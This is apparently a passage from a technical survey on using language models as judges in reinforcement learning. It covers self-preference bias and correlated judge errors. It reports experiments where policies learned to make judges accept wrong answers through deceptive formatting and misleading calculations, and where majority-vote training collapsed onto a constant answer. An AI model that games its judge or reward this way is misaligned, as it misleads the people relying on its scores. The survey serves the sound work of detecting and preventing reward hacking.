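A model may judge its own work too leniently. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own texts above others that people considered equally good, and that this self-preference was stronger in models better at recognizing their own writing. But a strong model may also prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better, a confound that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds in the early measurements. To separate bias from correct judgment, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with answer keys.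 It found that harmful self-preference, where the judge favors its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the judge itself handles badly, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

That pattern is unfortunate for self-training, because a model most needs a reliable judge on the questions it gets wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) found something similar across 21 models. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Filtering answers by a model's own verdicts also improved accuracy less than filtering by the verdicts of a model from another family.

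Using a judge from another model family helps a little. But when Zhou had other models score the same answers, without any further training, most of the deception worked on them too.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
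| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks, and different models find much the same things plausible. Let $s$ be the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges are otherwise independent, the chance that all of them accept satisfies

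$$\Pr(\text{all } N \text{ judges accept}) \;\ge\; F_1 \times F_2 \times \cdots \times F_N$$

The right side, where $F_i$ is judge $i$'s overall false-positive rate, is the rate at which all the judges would accept a wrong answer if they were independent. Suppose half of the wrong answers look bad and each of three judges accepts 20% of them, while the other half look good and each judge accepts 90% of those. Each judge then accepts 55% of the wrong answers overall. Three independent judges with that rate would all accept 17% of the wrong answers, but these three all accept 37%. If training then makes every wrong answer look good, all three accept 73%. No voting rule based on the same verdicts can avoid this shift, since a majority vote or a weighted average still goes up when every judge becomes more favorable.

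The measured correlation was milder than in this example. Independent judges with the same individual rates would have unanimously passed 47% of the trained model's wrong answers, and the three real judges unanimously passed 55%, so most of the failure came from each judge's own leniency. Using unanimous approval as the training reward did more damage. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14B judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

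Deception does not always carry over this well between judges. Wrong answers that fooled Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those that fooled larger Qwen judges fooled it only partly. Llama was also the least affected judge in Zhou's table. An outside judge can therefore still expose an exploit by disagreeing, but its approval is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

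Models make similar mistakes even when one hasn't been trained against the other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies and architectures.

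Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert such correlations into a number of independent judges. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Five smaller open models, each used with two different judging prompts, made up a panel of ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were over 90% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the three frontier models alone still had the more accurate majority vote, so independence is not worth having at any price. (The effective size describes how much to trust an average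 over many verdicts. It doesn't predict how often the panel is right.)

Judges also reject some of the same correct answers, which distorts agreement less visibly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training set, Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. A policy that stops giving answers its judge rejects will agree with that judge more. Neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the loss. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

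In the same experiment, the policy memorized the wrong answers that a lenient judge rewarded on the training questions, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This seems to conflict with Zhou, whose policy fooled the judge on test questions it had never seen. The results probably differ because a worked solution has a style that the policy can reuse on new questions, while a one-word fact offers little to imitate. Yue and Vance did find that a judge's preferences about the *form* of an answer carried over to new questions. Measuring the judge–truth gap only on training prompts could therefore overstate the problem for short factual answers.

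### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tried telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when unsure, but after training it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, a small change to the procedure, worked far better. The judge still saw the policy's answer, but the policy's answer passed only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. A Llama judge improved almost as much, to 3.5%.

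An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which here was about 7%. This judge was supposedly solving the problems itself, but its false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the policy's answers must have been influencing the judge's.

It is not entirely clear how much of the improvement comes from the judge committing to an answer before seeing the policy's, and how much comes from working the problem out at all, because the comparison changes both. The standard judge had to return a score and a brief explanation within 256 tokens. In the Gemma replication, the judge that solved problems without seeing the policy's answer had reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

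Having the judge solve each problem before grading prevented the exploitation when its verdicts were used as the training reward. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But accuracy stayed flat, so the reward kept the policy from getting worse but didn't improve it. The setting also favored the method. The judge solved 93% of the problems while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%, so the judge's answers were nearly as good as an answer key. In most self-training loops, the policy can reason as well as its judge, and the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

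Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it rejected their right answers when its own were wrong. Suppose a judge that grades this way is wrong on half of the questions the policy gets wrong, and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases. It will accept 30% of the policy's wrong answers. Once the policy overtakes the judge, further improvement starts to lower the reward. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same failure in ordinary grading, where a judge that is confident in its own wrong answer uses it as the reference.

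Zhou measured the threshold with programming problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs per problem, a judge picked the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked the choice. When the small model was its own judge, the gap between acceptance and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with sixteen, while the pass rate hardly moved. Having this judge commit to its own solution before judging widened the gap slightly, to 0.64, because its solutions were mostly wrong. The same step narrowed an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that.

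The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, such as a number. It doesn't work for essays, because two good essays on the same subject won't match.

### Judges that held up

Simonds and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion about self-judging a year earlier. Their first task was Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself, using four judging prompts. With three of them, the policy learned to make the judge accept wrong solutions through deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. The fourth prompt spelled out the checks and resisted such exploits. With it, performance rose by about 20% over the baseline, as it did when a program checked the solutions.

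They then used GPT-4o to judge a stronger Qwen model on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest. The Qwen model's average rose from 50% to 67% and was still rising when the team ran out of budget, even though GPT-4o scored only 42% on the exam. GPT-4o's verdicts stayed consistent with the truth under every prompt they tried. The exam has only 20 problems, so the average gain is between three and four problems.

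The tasks explain part of the difference from Zhou's result. One can check an integral by differentiating it and a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic, and both checks are much easier than finding the solution. For a grade-school word problem, the surest check is to solve it again. Simonds and colleagues also passed the judge only the text inside the answer tags, so it saw no argument for the answer, while Zhou's and Wang's judges received the worked solution. Finally, the policy in Simonds's experiments could reason, so it could produce better answers for the judge to reward.

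GPT-4o may have been too good a judge to fool, and Wang's data partly support this explanation. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less. The false-positive rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge rose 97% of the way from its starting value to 100%, while that of the 7-billion-parameter one rose 37% of the way. Across all twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less (a correlation of −0.69). Size alone is a poor guide, since other judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 67% and 85%. Even the best judge produced no clear gain in accuracy on GSM8K, whereas training with the answer key produced a clear gain for the larger policy.

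A better judge therefore slows and limits exploitation, but the easier check and the hidden reasoning probably mattered at least as much in Simonds's experiments. Those experiments differ from Zhou's in all three respects, so we can only guess how much each contributed.

### When the judge changes too

If the policy is its own judge, a rise in acceptance may have nothing to do with the answers. *What Is Missing* (2026) suggests that such a moving judge may also make training less stable, because the target keeps shifting. Regrading old answers reveals drift in the judge. A fuller test includes the new answers too, and has the old and new checkpoints each judge both sets. Here is an invented example:

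| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge accepts | 60% | 63% |
| New judge accepts | 78% | 85% |

The training log contains only the 60% and the 85%, and most of this apparent 25-point gain comes from a more lenient judge. The old judge rates the new answers just 3 points higher than the old ones. The new judge rates the *old* answers 18 points higher than the old judge did, a difference due entirely to the change in judge. The remaining 4 points arise because the switch to the new judge raises scores more for new answers than for old ones, as one would expect if the judge and the model had drifted together.

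If the old judge's score had risen by 22 points instead, the test would have shown that the answers changed, but not that they improved. Zhou ran this half of the test with the starting model as a frozen judge. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% on the old wrong answers to 89% on the new ones, and for an 8-billion-parameter model the rate rose from 44% to 93%. Identifying these answers as more convincing errors required the answer key. It is therefore best to fill in the table separately for right and wrong answers.

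*DRACO* compared judges by replaying saved judging requests rather than by doing a separate training run with each judge, because in separate runs each judge would also have shaped the answers it was grading.

A judge that changes during training may improve. In *J-Zero* (2026), where the judge trains alongside the policy, the judge's accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest gain on chat. But whether a judge appears to improve can depend on the benchmark. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose and then fell, while its agreement with GPT-4 rose slightly each round, from 60.1% to 64.5%, on pairs the judge had picked from the starting model's responses.

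Falling agreement with an outside judge can also be harmless. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checked a self-judging programming agent against another company's model on 200 comparisons every ten steps. Agreement fell late in training while the agent kept improving. But the agent only judged between patches that had already passed all the tests, so its mistakes could do only limited damage.

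*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates the judge half of the test for long runs. The current judge rescores a fixed set of human-labeled answers at regular intervals, mixed in with its ordinary work, and a statistical test tracks the difference between its scores and the labels. The method detected a silent switch between two Gemini models in all 60 trials and never attributed the change to the system being judged. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, which Li describes as common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

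However, the fixed set contains none of the answers the policy has since learned to write, so a frozen judge will still pass the test even if the policy has learned to fool it. To catch this, some of the labeled answers have to come from the current policy.

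## Why do models trained on their own majority answers improve and then collapse?

A majority vote among the policy's own answers is another judge that changes with every update. It needs no labels, second model or judging prompt, and on math problems it can work nearly as well as an answer key for hundreds of training steps. In many runs, though, the votes eventually become almost unanimous while accuracy collapses.

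### The cheapest way to win every vote

The consensus reward gives 1 to each response whose final answer is the most common one among the samples for its prompt, and 0 to the rest. The average reward for a prompt is therefore the majority answer's share of the samples, whether or not that answer is right. This average reaches 1 only when all the responses agree, but the reward doesn't compare answers across prompts. A policy that answers "1" to every question gets a perfect score, as does a policy that is always right, but the first is far easier to learn. The reward can't change either policy further, because all responses get the same reward and every advantage is zero.

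*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that voting sharpens the policy on each prompt, much as the log-probability reward does in Fu and colleagues' model. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training to the optimum on one round's votes would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real training step achieves only part of that increase, but the majority answer's probability approaches 1 as long as the steps keep making progress and the majority answer stays the same.

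Taking more samples fixes only some of the wrong labels. A small sample can miss the policy's most likely answer by chance, which happens less often with 64 responses than with 16. But if the most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes a wrong label more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school contest. Almost all the majority answers were wrong throughout training, yet the majority's share of the vote rose to nearly 100% as accuracy fell to zero. More generally, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with problem difficulty.

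### The rise and the fall

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in math, on three sets of problems and tested it on recent contests. On two of the sets, training on majority answers worked about as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy roughly doubled. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. With majority answers, accuracy there at first rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked around steps 400 to 600 and then fell, while accuracy with true answers kept rising. At 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass over the data.

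As accuracy collapsed, the consensus reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with a few incoherent words or symbols and the final answer 1. For example, its whole response to a question about perfect squares was "espionage" and that answer. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training went beyond two passes, so the earlier success there depended partly on stopping early enough.

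A small labelled set was enough to choose the stopping point. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped where accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. A slow decline could easily go undetected with so few problems, but the decline here was steep enough to detect.

A high consensus reward does not by itself predict a collapse in accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly reached about 0.9, and accuracy held up through three passes. It also held up when the model trained on the 30 problems of a single contest, although the model settled on one answer to nearly every problem. They suggest that a small set stops providing a training signal once each problem has a settled answer. With a long supply of new, hard problems, training keeps rewarding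 any behavior that raises agreement on problems the model hasn't seen.

Consensus also rises when models train on true answers, because correct answers to the same problem match. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared training on true answers with training on majority votes, using AIME problems. With voting, the majority's share of answers rose much faster and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy stopped improving around step 125. The warning sign is therefore agreement that keeps rising after held-out accuracy has stopped improving.

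Better training settings seem to delay the collapse without preventing it. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DAPO with five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses. Performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable combination. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short responses, since each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. The voting reward was among the slowest to fail. He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses as a quick measure of how much it would gain from training on true answers.

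### One answer for every question

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's final answers through a collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by majority vote on 7,500 math problems. The maximum reward was 2, which apparently included one point for a readable answer.

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 1.354 | 1.996 |
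| Accuracy | 44.0% | 2.4% |

By the end, almost every response gave the answer 1. The true answer was 1 for about 2.4% of the problems, so the model scored exactly what always answering 1 would.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give an odder example from science questions. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, it answered one question about preparing a sugar solution and another about the top speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the second, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both and earned the full reward. Comparing the reasoning with the final answer would have exposed this, but would help less with the model that wrote "espionage", which had no reasoning left to compare.

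Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortcut. The reward depends only on the few tokens of the final answer, and the easiest way to raise it is to make a common answer more likely regardless of the reasoning before it. They tested this by blocking updates to the answer tokens, so that the reward could change only the reasoning. Accuracy then rose from 53.0% to 64.4% and ended at 63.7%. Their method also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one, which rewards each response according to how many others gave the same answer, so blocking the updates may not fully explain the result.

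All three runs that used separate reward models to score the reasoning still collapsed within about 40 steps. Accuracy fell less with a larger starting model. With 14 billion parameters, accuracy under voting rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

Another remedy is to check the majority answer before rewarding it. *JURY-RL* (2026) requires a formal proof that the answer is correct. When the proof check failed, rewarding the majority answer anyway did worse than using plain voting for every problem. Giving no reward in those cases was safer, though the model then learned nothing from them.

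### Fast and slow saturation

How quickly the training reward levels off may indicate whether a model is learning something general. Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward $\bar r_t$ comes within 1% of its maximum for the run:

$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\,t : \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\,\}$$

They measured it by training models on eight problems with true answers. The table shows how much each model had gained on MATH-500, a standard math test, by its saturation step.

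| Model | Training problems | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Math | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Math | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Science | 61 | 7.3 points |

As the Qwen model's reward slowly rose, its held-out accuracy rose too, and the gains transferred from science to math. The Llama model reached its maximum reward sooner, but its gains transferred less to other subjects. Most models improved little after their reward saturated.

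A test with false labels supports the view that Llama was memorizing. Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to some training problems with the model's most common wrong answer. On math, Llama's reward rose at almost the same rate no matter how many labels were false, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Its held-out accuracy was worse once half the labels were false. The Qwen models kept most of their gains on math and science with up to 70% false labels.

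Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to reasoning. An AI judge found that the Llama model's correct answers on math often didn't follow from the steps before them. The variety of the model's responses was a poor guide to the difference. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning lengthened the climb and improved held-out results, including under majority voting. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help under majority voting. This is better evidence than a comparison between model families because the researchers changed the model deliberately, but better reasoning could have caused both the slow climb and the gains.

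The saturation step predicts gains only roughly. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size saturated after only 161 steps on science, yet gained 32.3 points on MATH-500, more than the math-specialized model did. Some of Qwen's larger gains may also come from learning the answer format, because the Qwen models were base models, while the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions.

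The saturation step can be misleading when the reward is based on consensus, because a policy that collapses onto one answer reaches its maximum reward through that collapse. If the collapse happens after 500 steps, the run has a late saturation step and looks like slow, healthy learning. The maximum reward is also unknown until the run ends. A long climb in reward suggests real improvement only if held-out accuracy is rising too.

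### Why so many wrong labels do so little harm

Even if voting only makes the policy surer of its existing answers, it may raise accuracy because training on one problem can correct answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, with low uncertainty as the reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. But when they trained on each of six problems where the top-scoring response was usually wrong, the model learned to solve two other problems it had never trained on. This was a favorable test, because they had picked two problems that the model could also fix when trained on them directly. Still, the improvement must have come through the parameters that all the problems share.

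Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) build on this idea in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the gradients from many prompts and applies the total to one set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that prompt, so a wrong label hardly affects the model's output on its own problem. In the first batch of their main run, 76 of the analyzed prompts had a wrong majority answer. They estimate that the batch's update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those prompts.

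What matters is whether the errors add up across the batch. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that true labels would produce and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from majority labels on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

$\lambda$ is the *shrinkage*, the share of the true update that is missing under voting. Shrinkage has much the same effect as a lower learning rate. $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the true update and moves the policy in a different direction. Its length relative to that of the true update, $R = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert$, is the *misdirection*.

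Suppose a share $w$ of the $m$ prompts in a batch have wrong labels. Then

$$R^2 = w\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(wm-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_g}$$

where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one prompt's error and one prompt's true gradient. The *coherence* $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors from different prompts point the same way, and $\rho_g$ does the same for the true gradients. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero, and the true signal outgrows them as the batch gets larger. If they share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal.

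For example, take 30% wrong labels, errors as large as the true gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$, close to the value that Wilson and colleagues measured. The formula gives these values for the misdirection:

| Prompts per batch | Errors in unrelated directions ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors in a shared direction ($\rho_e = 0.045$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

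With small batches, the two kinds of error look about equally bad. Larger batches nearly eliminate the first kind and hardly reduce the second.

The majority-vote errors that Wilson and colleagues measured mostly cancelled out across prompts. At the start of training, these errors were 30 to 60 times less aligned across prompts than the true gradients were, about the same as errors from a random reward. On all five models tested, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average true update, within measurement error. These comparisons left out prompts where true labels give no signal because the responses were all right or all wrong. For the main model, including those prompts raised the misdirection in a single batch from 0.43 to 0.75 but hardly changed the average direction.

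### Random flips and shared rules

To separate the number of errors from their structure, Wilson and colleagues took the true labels and flipped some of them in two ways. One was random. The other followed a rule that was the same for every prompt, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect responses right. The table shows the cosine between the resulting average update and the true one, corrected for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.)

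| Labels flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping labels only shrinks the update, because right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. But when the shared rule flips 30% of labels, training pushes the policy slightly away from the right answers.

The size of the errors matters as well as their coherence. An ordinary reward model's errors were at least as coherent as those from the shared rule, yet its average update had a cosine of 0.98 with the true update. That small deviation would still point the same way at every step, and learning an exploit requires that consistency.

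Voting also fell short of true labels over a whole run, despite the agreement at each step. After 20 steps, voting had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 points and true labels by 26.2. But the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Voting mostly made answers more consistent, as in Wang's experiments with other judges. But of 66 hard test problems where the original majority was wrong, 13 had a right majority after training with voting, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone.

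Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Doubling the batch didn't close it, so misdirection within each step is probably not the cause. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, so they added up a little faster than unrelated errors would. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true gradients.

Early in training, the wrong majority might be 12 on one problem and 7/3 on another, and rewarding those answers pulls the policy in unrelated directions. A collapse may begin once the same wrong answer wins on many problems, because rewarding it then changes the policy in the same way each time, so it wins on still more problems. In Ye and colleagues' run, the errors all converged on the answer 1, which fits this account. But Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 26 steps, and didn't measure gradients during a collapse.

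If this account is right, labels from a fixed copy of the starting model should break the cycle, because they don't change as the policy moves toward a constant answer. Shafayat and colleagues found that such labels kept training stable, with results comparable to voting. But at step 20 of Wilson and colleagues' run, labels from the starting model delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for fresh labels, even though they were right nearly as often (33% of prompts compared with 35%).

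Those figures also show that the error rate alone is a poor guide to the direction of an update. About two thirds of the fresh majority labels were wrong, yet the update still went in nearly the right direction, whereas flipping just 10% of true labels by a shared rule visibly skewed it. Developers with a small labelled set should therefore check *which* wrong answers win the vote as well as how many. Wrong answers scattered across the problems are fairly harmless, but the same wrong answer on unrelated problems, or a run of unusually short wrong answers, is a reason to stop training.

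Part of this check needs no labels, because a program can count how often the most common final answer appears across *different* problems. If 1 is the true answer to about 2% of math problems, a policy that gives it 10% of the time is worth inspecting. The count is less useful for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where answers repeat anyway. It also misses errors that recur across problems but produce different answers, such as forgetting to convert units.

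## Does growing distance from the starting model signal exploitation?

KL divergence from the starting model, which most training programs already log, usually grows when a policy exploits its judge, because the policy is producing responses that the starting model rarely produced. It also grows when a policy learns to solve harder problems, so growth alone is an ambiguous warning sign. In the best-studied experiments, quality first rises with divergence and then falls, and the turning point depends on the judge, the training method and the task.

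### Estimating the distance

Computing the KL divergence exactly would take a sum over every possible response. Programs instead sample $S$ responses from the trained policy and average the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, adding it up token by token:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

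This estimate is correct on average, but a small sample can make it noisy or even negative, though the true divergence is never negative. It sums over tokens, so it also grows with response length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response contributes 1 nat and a 1,000-token response contributes 10, so a rise in KL may only mean that responses got longer.

Many training libraries use another formula, which John Schulman popularized. It averages $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. The result is never negative and has the same expected value as the simple average, but it can fail when the policy has moved far from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the trained policy gives the second answer only once in 10,000 responses. The true KL is 0.69 nats. About 99% of batches of 100 samples contain only the first answer, and for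 those the simple average gives 0.69 but Schulman's formula gives 0.19. The rest of its expected value comes from rare samples that contribute almost 5,000 nats each.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, ran into this problem with a GPT-2 model they had trained by DPO to write positive movie reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the simple average was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's formula gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Their own estimator replaces each token's log ratio with the exact KL over all possible next tokens. This takes little extra computation, never gives a negative estimate, and reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

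A KL penalty affects training through its gradient, and a good estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding the simple log ratio to the training loss produces a gradient that averages to zero. This adds noise without holding the policy back, and it made some of the paper's training runs unstable. Subtracting the same quantity from the reward gives the correct gradient. The penalty weight in a configuration file therefore doesn't show how far the policy has moved, which has to be measured separately.

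### Distance without direction

Even a perfect estimate of the KL contains no information about quality. Suppose the starting model does something in 10% of its responses, and the trained policy does it every time but is otherwise unchanged. Each response that does it is now ten times as likely, so the KL is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats, whether the behavior is solving the problem or flattering the user.

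By the same arithmetic, some exploits require very little movement. If half of the starting model's responses already contain a feature that the judge overrates, always including it moves the policy only 0.7 nats. A policy can also move far from the starting model without changing the judge's score or the quality of its responses, for example by switching between equally good phrasings.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

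The standard curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the gold reward, and its preferences served as training data for proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas describe the gain in gold reward over the starting model:

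$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ sets how fast the judge's errors reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in DPO.) Both are constant for a given judge and method, and larger judges had smaller $\beta$.

The gain peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta d$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

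In best-of-n, the number of samples fixes the distance:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, rank all the starting model's responses by the judge's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample has a uniformly distributed rank $u$, and the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the log of that density over the best-of-n distribution gives the formula above. The formula assumes no ties, so it overstates the distance when many responses get the same score.

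Here is the case of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

| Samples ($n$) | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

The judge's score rises all the way down the table, while the gold gain peaks at a KL of 4 and disappears at a KL of 16. The gold gain is within about 10% of its peak anywhere from 16 to 1,000 samples, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact stopping point.

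Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it on new data up to $n = 60{,}000$ and found that it still fit. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at short distances because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

A KL threshold doesn't carry over between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning used far more KL both to reach its gains and to lose them. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the judge's score instead of against KL. Policy size mattered less, as gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

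### Why a penalty doesn't fix the judge

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which discourages distance from the starting model, raised the proxy reward at a given distance but made no measurable difference to the gold reward there. The penalized run followed the same gold reward curve and stopped sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

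Liu and colleagues found a similar result with newer models. They trained a Llama policy against their 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately, using penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, and every run ended in similar exploitation. They don't report how far each policy moved from the starting model, so we can't tell whether a penalty strong enough to keep the policy very close would have prevented the exploitation.

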